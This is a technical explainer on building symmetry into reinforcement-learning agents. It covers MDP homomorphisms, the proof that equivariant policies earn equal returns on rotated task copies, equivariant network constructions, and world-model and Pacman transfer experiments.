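An older way to reach the same conclusion is to remove the redundancy from the problem before solving it. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed the theory behind this approach, called MDP homomorphisms, in the early 2000s. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues connected it to neural networks in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020).

A homomorphism maps a full problem onto a reduced one. A function σ maps each state to an abstract state and, for each state s, a function α_s maps each action to an abstract action. For the reduced problem to be faithful to the full one, the reward for an abstract state and action must equal the reward for every original pair that maps to them. The probability of reaching an abstract state must also equal the total probability of reaching the original states that σ maps to it.

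The small maze has seven open cells, so across its four orientations the full problem has 28 states and, with four moves in each, 112 state-action pairs. The map σ rotates each maze so that the start is at the bottom left, and α_s applies the same rotation to the moves. The reduced problem has seven states and 28 state-action pairs.

Once an agent has solved the reduced problem, it can lift the solution back. Suppose it is at the start of the maze that has been turned clockwise. It finds the corresponding abstract state, looks up the best move there, which is up, and takes the original move that α_s sends to up, which is right. If several original actions map to one abstract action, the standard lifting shares the probability equally among them:

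π↑(a | s) = π̄(α_s(a) | σ(s)) / n,

where π̄ is the policy for the reduced problem and n is the number of actions in s that map to the same abstract action as a. For the upright pole, left and right both map to a single abstract push, so n = 2 and each gets half the probability, just as in the construction above.

Ravindran and Barto proved that lifting an optimal policy for the reduced problem gives an optimal policy for the full problem. Van der Pol and colleagues add that when the homomorphism comes from a symmetry group, every lifted policy is equivariant. Engineers can therefore train an agent with an equivariant network on the full problem without constructing the reduced one. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) stresses that this depends on the rewards and transitions being invariant.

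Homomorphisms are more general than symmetries. Suppose a lamp in the corner of the maze flickers at random, is on 90% of the time and affects nothing else. Swapping "on" and "off" is not a symmetry, because it changes the transition probabilities, but a homomorphism can drop the lamp from the state. An agent that ignored the lamp would transfer to mazes with any pattern of flickering. Rotation equivariance alone does not give a network this ability.

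Continuous symmetries remove whole dimensions from the learning problem. Yu and Lee (2025), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, use the fact that a drone's dynamics do not depend on which compass direction the scene faces. Turning a state about the vertical axis gives a circle of equivalent states, so the problem has one fewer dimension. Tilting the scene is not a symmetry, because gravity still points down.

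### The return is the same on every copy

The results so far concern optimal behaviour, but a trained agent is seldom optimal, so transfer needs a result that also covers suboptimal policies. Cioba and colleagues prove that, for episodes of fixed length, the value function of any equivariant policy is invariant, whether the policy is good or bad.

We can see why by following a single episode. Let c be a training task and gc its transformed copy, and suppose the copy starts in gs₀ exactly as often as the original starts in s₀. In the original, the probability of the episode s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is

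p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Now transform every state and action in the episode. The starting probability stays the same by assumption. Each policy factor stays the same because the policy is equivariant, which for a policy with random choices means that π(ga | gs) = π(a | s). Each transition factor stays the same because the environment is symmetric. So the transformed episode is exactly as likely in the copy as the original episode is in the original task. The rewards match step by step, so the two episodes have the same return. Since g is reversible, every episode in the copy has exactly one partner in the original. Averaging over all of them gives

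J(π, gc) = J(π, c).

The argument does not depend on how the agent learned, how long it trained or what its weights are, so it applies even to an untrained equivariant network.

Yu and Lee use nearly the same pairing to show that a transformed optimal flight path is also optimal. If a better path existed from the transformed starting point, reversing the transformation would give a better path from the original starting point, so the original path could not have been optimal.

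The equality holds for each task and its copy, but the average over the test set can still differ from the average over the training set. Suppose an agent trains on two mazes and averages 0.9 on the easier one and 0.3 on the harder one, or 0.6 overall. If the test set has one turned copy of the easier maze and three of the harder one, the agent averages (0.9 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.45. The generalisation gap is 0.15, although the agent does as well on every copy as on its original. The gap is guaranteed to be zero only if the test set gives each orbit the same weight as the training set.

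### What else has to be symmetric

The proof requires symmetry in everything that affects an episode, including the starting states, the time limit and the set of actions, so a symmetric network alone is not sufficient. In one robot experiment, Wang and colleagues let a gripper move by −2, 0 or 2 centimetres along each of two axes. A quarter turn maps these moves onto one another, but an eighth of a turn maps a 2-centimetre move along one axis to about 1.4 centimetres along both, which the robot cannot choose. The guarantee therefore covers only quarter turns.

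The observation must also rotate with the scene. Wang and colleagues use a depth image taken from directly above the gripper. If the camera looked from the side, rotating the objects on the table would not rotate the image. A visible robot arm causes a similar problem because it stays attached to its base while the objects rotate. In both cases the physics is still symmetric, but the network's built-in image rotation doesn't match how the image changes when the objects rotate. A score counter in the corner of a game screen would have the same effect.

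If the agent receives a goal as an input, the goal has to transform along with the state. For example, when the scene turns 90 degrees clockwise, the agent's behaviour should turn with it only if the goal "top-right corner" becomes "bottom-right corner". *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the state and the goal as one larger state, so the ordinary proof applies.

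If an agent has memory, its actions also depend on what it has seen before. The rule that updates the memory must then be equivariant, and the group must leave the initial memory unchanged. Otherwise, two agents in equivalent mazes could start with memories that do not correspond under the symmetry, and their behaviour could diverge further with each step. If both conditions hold, the earlier argument about episodes still applies, with the history in place of the state.

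Finally, the step that turns the network's output into an action has to respect the symmetry. Always taking the most likely action requires a rule for breaking ties, and a rule such as "take the first action on the list" is not symmetric. The same applies to a planner, which tries out sequences of actions in a model and carries out the best one.

The value estimate does not have to be symmetric if the agent uses it only during training. It may affect which policy the agent learns, but the equal-return proof requires only that the policy be equivariant. Zhen and colleagues encourage symmetry with a penalty that fades to zero by the end of training, so the finished policy may be close to equivariant but has no exact guarantee.

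### How much the guarantee is worth

A symmetric agent earns the same return on every copy of its training task in the orbit, whether that return is good or bad. If it earns 0.6 on the training task, where the best possible return is 1, it earns 0.6 on every copy. The guarantee covers even a policy that picks every move with equal probability, because that policy is exactly equivariant under rotations.

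The equality does give a simple formula for comparing a symmetric agent with a plain one. If the test set consists of copies, with each orbit weighted as in training, the symmetric agent's test return equals its training return, and therefore

Δ_test = Δ_train + GenGap(π_plain).

Suppose the plain agent earns 0.7 in training and 0.25 on the copies, while the symmetric agent earns 0.6 on both. The symmetric agent is then worse in training (Δ_train = −0.1) but better on the test (Δ_test = 0.35), because the plain agent has a gap of 0.45. If the plain agent had trained in every orientation and closed its gap, Δ_test would equal Δ_train, and the symmetric agent would be 0.1 worse on both.

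The theory can't fully establish the claim that symmetry improves transfer and leaves training performance unchanged. If Δ_train is zero, the benefit on copies is exactly the plain agent's gap, but the proof doesn't show that Δ_train is zero. Its value depends on learning speed and on what the network can represent, so it has to be measured in experiments.

Equivariance guarantees nothing about tasks outside the orbit of a task the policy already solves. A rotation-equivariant policy that solves the small maze in all four orientations could also solve its mirror image, or it might walk into a wall for ever. This is because equivariance relates the policy's behaviour on tasks within an orbit, but not between orbits. An actual network shares weights between orbits, which may well help, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

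Even when a test set contains some copies of training tasks, the guarantee may put only loose limits on the average test return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the agent earned 0.6 in training on a single maze, and one test maze in ten is a rotated copy of it. The copies contribute 0.06 to the average test return. The other nine tenths could contribute anything from 0 to 0.9, so the guarantee only places the average between 0.06 and 0.96.

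### A test with world models

The world models that Hongbo Wang trained on a limited range of orientations test the same principle. An encoder E turns an observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor f predicts the next list from this one and an action. In the control experiments, a planner uses these predictions to choose actions, rather than a policy trained by reward. The results therefore show how symmetry transfers prediction, and planning with it, but are only indirect evidence about agents that learn a policy from reward.

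The error measure compares the model's mistakes with how much the world actually changed:

error = Σ ‖f(E(s), a) − E(s′)‖² / Σ ‖E(s′) − E(s)‖².

A model that predicts no change scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0. Suppose the encoder and predictor are both equivariant, and the group acts on the lists of numbers in a way that preserves the distances between them, as a rotation does. If the scene turns, the prediction and the true next list turn together, so the distance between them stays the same. The distance in the denominator also stays the same, so the error doesn't change. As with the equal-return proof, this holds for any weights.

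The training data covered part of the group, for example a quarter of the circle, and Wang tested the models on held-out data rotated through the rest. The table gives the error on the worst unseen orientation divided by the error on the familiar ones. The ordinary model had several times as many parameters, and its training data included no rotated copies. "PushT" is a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into a target position, and the point clouds represent synthetic three-dimensional objects.

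| Data | Symmetric model | Ordinary model, median of five runs | Ordinary model, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, rotations | 1.00 | 12.7 | 9.8 to 15.2 |
| Point clouds, rotations | 1.00 | 17.2 | 8.1 to 23.2 |
| Point clouds, rotations and shifts | 1.00 | 24.8 | 19 to 157 |

The column of 1.00s isn't independent evidence, because the proof guarantees that value. Wang treats it as a check that the code is equivariant. The ordinary model's failure is more informative because it could have turned out otherwise, but some of its numbers need careful reading. In one PushT run, the ordinary model's error was 1.14 on the familiar orientations, worse than predicting no change, so its ratio does not describe a model that was competent to begin with. The largest ratios in the bottom row come from shifting objects to coordinates the ordinary model had never seen, whereas the symmetric model subtracts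 each object's centre.

A cleaner comparison comes from 1,240 movements of a real robot arm, recorded over 40 episodes. At the original orientations, the two models had almost the same error, 0.003 for the symmetric model and 0.004 for the ordinary one. When the movements were randomly rotated in three dimensions, the ordinary model's average error was about 11 times as high, and the symmetric model's did not change.

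In another PushT experiment, an ordinary model failed mainly at predicting the block's direction. On the worst unseen quarter of the circle, its error for the block's direction rose from 0.77 to 2.33, while its error for the pusher's own position rose from 0.002 to 0.09, which is still small. The symmetric model's error for the block's direction was 0.56 everywhere, which is lower than the ordinary model's but still high.

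The learning curves for the point clouds show the limitation more clearly. The ordinary model had 7.4 times as many parameters, and every run had 600 training updates.

| Training interactions | Symmetric, all orientations | Ordinary, familiar orientations | Ordinary, all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

On familiar orientations, the symmetric model's error was higher than the ordinary model's at every training-set size, and twice as high with 512 interactions. Wang warns that errors of different models are not strictly comparable, because each model measures change in its own internal units. Over all orientations, the ordinary model was always worse than predicting no change. It did better with longer training. Its error over all orientations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 interactions but rose to 0.96 with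 8,192, so more data from the same narrow range eventually made it worse elsewhere.

Part of the symmetric model's shortfall comes from the kind of network Wang used. When two objects exerted a twisting force on each other, the symmetric model's error on familiar orientations was 0.30, against 0.07 for the ordinary model, because its layers could not compute the product of vectors that the force depends on. Adding a suitable symmetric layer closed about a quarter of the gap. Wang also generated the point-cloud data with the same kinds of symmetric operation that the network uses, which favoured the symmetric model. Natural data may be harder for it to fit.

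#### From prediction to control

To test control, Wang ran each of 48 PushT tasks at a familiar orientation and at unseen ones, using the same random seeds, so differences in difficulty between tasks did not affect the comparison. Both models were run with a symmetric planner, which limited each action to a disc and rotated its random exploration with the task. With the symmetric model, the final error in the block's angle averaged 7.28 degrees at every orientation, and no task's error changed by more than 0.00005 degrees. With the ordinary model, the error was on average 3.68 degrees higher at unseen orientations (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 6.02).

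Wang then repeated the test with a planner that limited actions to a square, which looks the same after a quarter turn but not after, say, a 30-degree turn. The symmetric model's average error still did not change detectably, but its error on individual tasks now changed by as much as 34 degrees. The planner alone broke the exact guarantee, since the model was as symmetric as before.

In a harder version, the planner had to bring a three-dimensional object to a goal pose, given only the encoder's description of the goal. The table shows the remaining error in degrees, averaged over 24 tasks.

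| Model | Familiar orientation | Unseen pose 1 | Unseen pose 2 | Unseen pose 3 | Unseen pose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary | 15.2 | 16.6 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 48.7 |

The ordinary model did slightly better than the symmetric model on the familiar pose and one unseen pose, but much worse on two others. The symmetric model was equally mediocre on all five poses, closing only about half the initial distance to the goal. Wang makes no claim about how often either model completes a task. In PushT, few attempts with either model got both the block's position and its angle right.

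#### Rotated training data as an alternative

This comparison may be unfair because the ordinary model never saw rotated data, while the symmetric one had rotations built in. Wang therefore trained ordinary models on randomly rotated copies of the data. The ratio of error on unseen cases to error on familiar ones fell to 1.06 in two dimensions and 1.46 in three when the copies covered the whole rotation group, but stayed at 38 or more when they covered only a narrow range of angles.

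With enough rotated data covering all orientations, the ordinary model eventually became more accurate on average than the symmetric model, though its accuracy varied more with orientation. This remaining asymmetry still had some effect in control. Over 288 tasks with a symmetric planner, the ordinary model trained without rotated data had 1.40 times as much orientation error at unseen rotations as at familiar ones. The ratio was 1.07 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.12) for the model trained on rotated data and 1.00 for the symmetric model, so the rotated data removed most of the loss but probably not all of it.

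## How is a symmetry built into an agent?

The guarantee of equal returns requires a policy that is equivariant for any values of its weights. Engineers can build one by restricting the weights of every layer, or by transforming the inputs and outputs of an ordinary network. Both methods can give exact equivariance, whereas a consistency loss, such as the reflection penalty in *PRISM* (2026), only encourages it. The two exact methods differ in the resources they require and the symmetry groups they can handle.

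### The constraint on one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of learned weights W. Let ρ_in(g) be the matrix that applies the transformation g to the layer's input, and ρ_out(g) the matrix that applies it to the output. The layer is equivariant if both orders of working give the same result:

W ρ_in(g) x = ρ_out(g) W x.

This must hold for every input, so x drops out and leaves a condition on the weights alone:

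W ρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g) W, for every g in the group.

Van der Pol and colleagues' simplest case, cart-pole, is small enough to work through by hand. The state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle and their velocities. Reflection changes the sign of all four, so ρ_in is −1 times the identity matrix. It also swaps the two actions, so ρ_out swaps the two outputs.

Suppose a single layer uses weight rows u and v to compute scores for "left" and "right" from the state s. Reflecting the state negates it, which has the same effect as changing the rows to −u and −v. Swapping the two scores has the same effect as changing the rows to v and u. The symmetry requires both operations to give the same result, so v = −u. The layer therefore has four free weights instead of eight, and its scores are u·s for left and −u·s for right. If each score also has a constant added to it, the same argument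 makes the two constants equal.

If u·s = 1, the scores are 1 and −1, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.88 for left and 0.12 for right. In the mirrored state, u·s = −1 and the probabilities are swapped. When the pole is upright and motionless, the two scores are equal, as the symmetry requires.

A useful network needs hidden layers, and between them a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU does not respect sign changes: it turns −3 into 0, while changing the sign after applying it to 3 gives −3. It does respect swaps, because it treats each number separately. Hidden layers therefore usually hold their numbers in pairs that the reflection swaps. For a layer from one such pair to another, the constraint gives

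```
W = | a  b |
    | b  a |
```

with two free weights instead of four. The value of a state must be invariant, so its output layer gives both members of a pair the same weight. A single linear layer from the state to the value would need w = −w, which forces every weight to zero, so the value network can't do without a hidden layer.

A stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant, as long as each layer's output transforms in the way the next layer is designed for. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) builds its policy network this way, with hidden layers whose outputs transform by permutation.

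Larger groups make the hand calculation tedious, so van der Pol and colleagues automated it with a formula they call the symmetriser:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g ρ_out(g)⁻¹ W ρ_in(g),

where |G| is the number of transformations. It turns any weight matrix into one that satisfies the constraint, and leaves a matrix that already does so unchanged. In cart-pole, take the arbitrary rows (3, 1, 0, 2) and (1, −1, 0, 4). The symmetriser returns half their difference, (1, 1, 0, −1), as the first row and its negative as the second.

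To build a layer, the program draws many random matrices and symmetrises them. It then uses a standard decomposition to extract a minimal set, V₁, …, V_r, whose weighted sums give all the others. The layer's weights are c₁V₁ + … + c_rV_r, and training adjusts only the numbers c₁ to c_r. The designer has to supply the transformations of the input and output but doesn't have to do any algebra.

### Images: group convolutions and steerable networks

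An ordinary convolution applies its filters at every position, and a group convolution also applies them in every orientation. If a filter responds to a wall directly above a cell, its rotated copies respond to walls to the right, below and to the left. All four share one set of weights, and each produces its own response map. When the maze rotates a quarter turn clockwise, each map rotates with it and becomes the map for the next direction, so the "above" map becomes the "right" map.

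Later layers take all four maps as input, and turning one of their filters also shifts the order of the maps. At the end, the network can keep the strongest response for each orientation and convert these four numbers into scores for the four moves. Van der Pol and colleagues' grid world also has a "stay still" action, whose score does not change under rotation.

In their network, the second layer of the ordinary version turns 16 maps into 32 with 5 × 5 filters, so it has 16 × 32 × 25 = 12,800 weights. The symmetric version divides the number of channels by √4 = 2 and stores four orientations of each, so it turns 32 maps into 64. Because it shares weights, it also has 12,800 free weights, but it performs 32 × 64 × 25 = 51,200 multiplications at each position, four times as many. A symmetric layer therefore needs more computation than an ordinary layer with the same number of parameters, and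 the difference grows with the size of the group.

Designers can use built-in symmetry to reduce the number of parameters in an agent's network. In *Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mondal, Nair and Siddiqi (2020) gave a Q-learning agent a symmetric feature extractor. Their network used 90% fewer parameters than the ordinary network in the game Snake and 34% fewer in Pacman.

They used a steerable network, which generalises the group convolution by letting the designer choose how the features at each position transform. Nguyen and colleagues describe three choices. A feature can be a plain number that moves with the image but keeps its value, an arrow that also turns, or a list with one entry per orientation that the rotation reorders. The filter k then has to satisfy

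k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹,

where x is now a position in the filter. This is the earlier constraint extended over space. If both input and output are plain numbers, it becomes k(gx) = k(x), so the filter itself must look the same after a quarter turn. A 3 × 3 filter then has three free weights, one for the centre, one for the edges and one for the corners, and cannot distinguish "wall above" from "wall to the right". With one output per orientation, all nine weights are free again.

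A layer can't store an entry for each of infinitely many angles. Nguyen and colleagues approximated continuous rotation with quarter turns to save computation, and also tried eighth turns. Features that rotate like arrows can handle every angle, but ReLU can't be applied to each of their components, because the result would depend on the direction of the axes.

Continuous groups are easier to handle when the agent receives a few physical quantities instead of an image. Yu and Lee build their drone controller with EMLP, a software library that generates network layers for a given group and given input and output transformations. Their actor has two hidden layers of 24 channels. When the scene rotates, position and velocity rotate with it. The controller expresses thrust and turning moments relative to the drone's body, so these stay the same and the policy is invariant. A second design expresses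 part of the control relative to the room, so that part must rotate with the scene. The designer's choice of coordinates therefore determines how the network's output must transform. Yu and Lee trained the same networks with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms without modifying them.

### Averaging an ordinary network

An engineer who already has a trained network f can make it symmetric by running it on every transformed copy of the input, undoing the transformation on each answer, and averaging:

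f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ f(gx).

The result is exactly equivariant because transforming x only reorders the terms in the sum. In *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) also restate a guarantee that averaging cannot raise the expected squared error if the correct answer is equivariant and the data are equally likely in every orientation. Under these conditions, averaging lowers the error by exactly the mean squared distance between f and f̄.

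The second condition matters a lot for transfer. Suppose the correct value of a state is 10, and an agent trained in one orientation predicts 10 there and 2 for the mirrored copy. Its mean squared error over both is (0 + 64)/2 = 32. Averaging the predictions gives 6 in each case, for an error of 16. The overall error halves, as the guarantee allows, but the prediction on the training task, which was perfect, is now off by 4. Averaging can therefore make an agent symmetric but worsen its training performance. In one of Zhou and colleagues' fluid simulations, whose starting conditions broke the symmetry of the physics, averaging brought no improvement.

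*Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023) compares plain averaging, known as equitune, with two variants meant to avoid this dilution. Equizero uses only the transformed copy on which the network's output scores best by some measure. For a Q-network, which estimates the return from each action, the measure is that estimate. λ-equitune takes a weighted average, and a small extra network learns the weights.

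For example, a cart-pole network might estimate a value of 2 for pushing left and 6 for pushing right. In the mirrored state, it might estimate 1 for left and 5 for right, which becomes 5 for left and 1 for right after swapping the actions back.

| Method | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Equitune: equal weights | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Equizero: copy with the highest estimate | 2 | 6 |
| λ-equitune: weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

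The average can't decide, while the other two push right. All three would give the mirrored answer in the mirrored state.

Basu and colleagues trained ordinary Q-networks with about 103,000 parameters on a grid world, cart-pole and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. They then applied equitune and equizero to the networks without further training. Over five runs, equitune did better than the plain networks, and equizero did better than both. Equizero relies on high estimates being accurate, but Q-networks can overestimate returns in states they have not seen. In image classification with convolutional networks, where they had no good measure for choosing a copy, equizero did worse than plain averaging and λ-equitune did best.

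All three methods run the network once per transformation. In a timing test with quarter turns and one image model, equitune and equizero each took about 14 seconds, and λ-equitune took 23.5. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) measures the computation needed for averaging by the number of transformed copies that receive a nonzero weight. It finds that approximate symmetry needs exponentially fewer copies than exact symmetry, which suggests that large groups become practical if the designer gives up the exact guarantee.

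### Turning the input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation transforms each input to a standard pose, passes it through an ordinary policy, and applies the inverse transformation to the resulting action, so the main network runs only once per input. This amounts to performing the reduction and lifting of an MDP homomorphism one input at a time.

The method works if the estimated pose turns with the input. Write c(x) for the transformation from the standard pose to the pose of x. The ordinary policy sees c(x)⁻¹x. If c(hx) = h c(x), then for a transformed input hx it sees

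(h c(x))⁻¹ hx = c(x)⁻¹ h⁻¹ hx = c(x)⁻¹x,

which is the same picture as before. It gives the same answer, and the final step turns that answer by an extra h.

*Eq.Bot* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to robot policies, including large models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output a movement. Such models usually cut the image into patches and label each with its position, and neither step preserves rotational symmetry. *Eq.Bot* leaves the policy's architecture unchanged and estimates the pose in one of two ways. One version uses a small group-convolutional network to score each quarter turn. The other runs an ordinary image encoder on all four rotated views and picks the view closest to a learned reference.

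How the program turns an action back depends on the kind of action. It can rotate a map of places to grasp directly, and for a small hand movement it changes only the direction. It has to convert joint angles to a hand position, rotate that, and convert the result back into joint angles the arm can reach. The command to open or close the gripper stays the same. If only the camera has turned, the robot's action should not turn. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) handles this case by adding a canonicaliser that makes a trained policy invariant to camera rotation. The canonicaliser is limited to a finite set of angles because earlier learned canonicalisers struggled with continuous ones.

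The condition c(hx) = h c(x) cannot be met when an input has a symmetry of its own. If a half turn h leaves a maze unchanged, then hx = x, so c(x) would have to equal h c(x), which is impossible. Two poses fit the maze equally well, and a fixed tie-breaking rule makes the agent favour one of two opposite moves. Rotating an image by an angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees also blurs its pixels slightly, so two pictures that differ only by a rotation no longer match exactly once they are aligned.

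Frame averaging handles ties by averaging over a small set of poses that depends on the input. *MIRROR* (2026) builds a robot policy this way, using transformations learned from recorded data. The policy is guaranteed to respect the symmetry only if the learned transformations form an exact group and transforming an average of actions gives the same result as averaging the transformed actions. Training encourages the transformations to form a group but doesn't ensure it.

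Turning every input to a consistent pose also doesn't help if the main network handles that pose badly. Mondal (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Structure and Symmetries of the World*, therefore trains the canonicaliser to prefer the orientation in which the main network learned. An image-segmentation network scored 45.6 on upright images and 27.7 on average over all four orientations. With a canonicaliser of 0.2 million parameters, it scored 35.8 on both, a loss of almost ten points on upright images. A canonicaliser of 1.9 million parameters raised both scores to 44.5. For a much larger segmentation model, the canonicaliser added 0.3% to the parameters and 7.3% to the running time.

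In a preliminary experiment, Mondal also wrapped a trained Pacman agent in a canonicaliser, which learned from 1,000 episodes of the agent's play.

| Screen | Ordinary agent | With canonicaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 129 | 126 |
| Turned 90° | 49 | 109 |
| Turned 180° | 53 | 115 |
| Turned 270° | 51 | 110 |

An exact wrapper would score the same in every row, so some of the symmetry is missing in practice. The test also followed the protocol of Mondal and colleagues, who retrained the last layer of their networks for the rotated screen, so these scores may not measure zero-shot transfer.

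### Objects and agents in any order

If an agent receives a list of ten identical obstacles, their order in the list carries no information. The same holds for a team of interchangeable robots. The symmetry group here consists of all reorderings, and for ten items it has 3,628,800 members, which is far too many to average over.

The weight constraint is easy to solve here. Suppose one number describes each of n robots, and the layer gives each robot one output. Reordering can carry any robot to any other and any pair to any other pair, so all the weights from a robot to itself must be equal, and so must all the weights between different robots:

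y_i = a x_i + b Σ_{j≠i} x_j.

For ten robots this leaves two free weights out of 100, and the same two work for a team of any size.

Graph networks replace these fixed weights with small learned functions. One function computes a message from each pair of objects. The network sums the messages sent to each object, and a second function combines that sum with the object's current features. Attention, the central operation of transformers, also sums over the other objects, but weights each one by how well its features match the receiver's. In both cases every object uses the same functions, so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Adding the outputs gives a value for the whole team that is invariant to the order of the inputs. The computation grows with the number of pairs rather than the number of possible orderings.

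Labelling each item with its place in the list breaks permutation symmetry. Without these labels, two robots in identical situations get identical action probabilities and can take different roles only by chance. Permutation symmetry does not make an agent symmetric under rotation, so designs such as the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer build rotation symmetry into attention separately. SymLA extends permutation symmetry to the learning rule.

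### Where each part of the agent needs symmetry

Many agents consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates returns during training. Some also have a memory or a world model.

| Part | Output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Action or action probabilities | Equivariant |
| Critic for a state | One value | Invariant |
| Critic for a state and an action | One value | Invariant when both transform together |
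| Q-network | One value per action | Equivariant: the values change places |
| Memory | Updated memory | Equivariant, with an unchanged starting memory |
| World model | Next state | Equivariant |
| World model | Reward | Invariant |

The requirement for the critic concerns efficient learning, since equal returns depend only on the finished policy.

If an agent has a memory, the symmetry must be built into that too, which is easy to overlook. Nguyen and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that keeps a running summary of the past, with learned gates that control what it stores and forgets. They computed all the gates with an equivariant convolution and started the memory at zero, which no rotation changes. When they put an ordinary LSTM between the equivariant parts instead, the agent began well in four robot tasks but then performed much worse than the fully symmetric one.

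A world model may use a larger symmetry group than the policy. Mondal points out that movement in a room can be symmetric even when the reward for reaching one fixed spot isn't. The model of movement can keep the full symmetry, and the agent can reuse that model when the reward changes.

A single unconstrained layer removes the guarantee that a network preserves a symmetry. Suppose the last hidden layer of a cart-pole network outputs (2, 0) in one state and (0, 2) in its mirror image. An unconstrained output layer might multiply the first number by 1 to score left and the second by 3 to score right. The scores are then (2, 0) and (0, 6), so the agent pushes left with probability 0.88 in the first state and right with probability 0.998 in the second, although symmetry requires these probabilities to be equal. Mondal and colleagues' network ends in an unconstrained layer, so whether it preserves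 the symmetry depends on training. The networks that van der Pol and colleagues used for Pong and Breakout also end in unconstrained layers. Their advantage over an ordinary network was much smaller in Breakout than in Pong, and van der Pol and colleagues suggest these layers as one possible reason.

Sometimes the spacing of a filter breaks the symmetry. On an image 21 pixels wide, a 7-pixel filter that moves two pixels at a time starts at positions 0, 2, …, 14, and its placement is the same from either end. On an image 22 pixels wide, it starts at the same positions but misses the last column, so it reads different parts of the scene after a half turn.

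Designers can often fix inputs that break the symmetry. Before training on Breakout, van der Pol and colleagues removed two small decorative blocks from the bottom corners of the screen. Nguyen and colleagues merged depth measurements from their real robot's two side-view cameras into a 3D point cloud, then computed the view from directly above the gripper. If an action grid allows only quarter turns, the designer can either restrict the symmetry group to quarter turns or let the robot move in any direction.

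### Checking the result

Exact equivariance holds for any weights, so engineers can test it before training. They feed the network a random input x and compute

‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

for every g. With ordinary computer arithmetic, an exact construction leaves an error of around one part in a million. A value of 0.1 points to a faulty layer, and testing the layers one by one will locate it.

Testing a network for equivariance can't detect a wrong choice of transformation. If a programmer turns images clockwise but action labels anticlockwise, the network can be perfectly equivariant under a symmetry that the environment does not have. To catch this mistake, the programmer can also test the environment by taking action a in state s and action ga in state gs, where g is the transformation, then checking that the rewards match and that applying g to the first outcome gives the second. A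 quarter turn will reveal the mistake, but a half turn won't, because it is the same in both directions.

Mondal tests trained models on every transformed copy of the test set and compares the average score with the score on the original. An invariant model would score the same on both, but equal scores do not prove invariance, because a model could fail on different examples in each orientation. Comparing individual outputs or matched episodes is a stricter test.

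### Which construction for which problem?

| Construction | Parameters | Work per decision | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetriser or EMLP | Fewer, or equal with wider layers | One run of a constrained network | Finite groups; EMLP also continuous ones |
| Group convolution | Fewer, or equal with more maps | One run, with work that grows with the group | Finite sets of rotations and reflections |
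| Steerable network | Fewer, or equal with more maps | One run | Also continuous rotations, with restricted nonlinear functions |
| Equitune and equizero | Unchanged | One run per transformation | Mainly finite groups |
| Canonicalisation | A small extra network | One run plus the pose estimate | Mostly finite sets of rotations for images |
| Attention or graph network | Independent of the number of objects | One run, with work that grows with the number of pairs | Reorderings |

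Some groups are unbounded, such as the changes of unit that multiply every length by any positive number, so no uniform average over them exists. Zhou and colleagues tried three substitutes for that average on physics problems. Two of them gave no consistent improvement on familiar data but could reduce errors by orders of magnitude on data far outside the training range.

Recent practice reflects how hard each method is to apply. Yu and Lee's small drone controller uses constrained layers throughout, while Deng and colleagues wrap canonicalisation around large robot models whose architectures would be hard to rebuild. Wrapping a finished network is convenient but not always more accurate. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on unlimited groups, models trained on invariant features from the start matched or beat ordinary models made symmetric afterwards.

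## Do the gains appear on rotated and reflected copies of training tasks?

The gains mostly appear on rotated and reflected copies of training tasks, though they are sometimes smaller than the theory predicts. According to the equal-return proof, the symmetric agent's lead on these copies equals its lead in training plus the ordinary agent's generalisation gap. Experiments can therefore show how much an ordinary agent's performance falls when its task is rotated or reflected, and how much of the predicted gain a real symmetric agent achieves with an imperfect network and a robot arm fixed to one side of the table.

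### Turning the screen

Mondal and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Atari game Pacman. They trained two Q-learning agents on the original screen. One was ordinary, and the other had a feature extractor that was equivariant under the eight rotations and reflections of a square. They then rotated the screen, froze all but the last layer of each network, and retrained that layer on the rotated game. The table gives the average reward over 200 episodes, for five seeds. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±5 points.

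| Screen | Ordinary agent | Symmetric agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original (training) | 129 | 125 |
| Turned 90° | 49 | 99 |
| Turned 180° | 53 | 104 |
| Turned 270° | 51 | 98 |

Over the three turned screens, the ordinary agent averaged 51 and the symmetric agent 100, a lead of about 49 points. In training, the ordinary agent scored 129 and the symmetric agent about 4 points less, with overlapping confidence intervals. An exactly symmetric agent would score the same on turned screens as in training, so it would have scored about 125 there and led by about 74 points. The actual lead was about two thirds of that.

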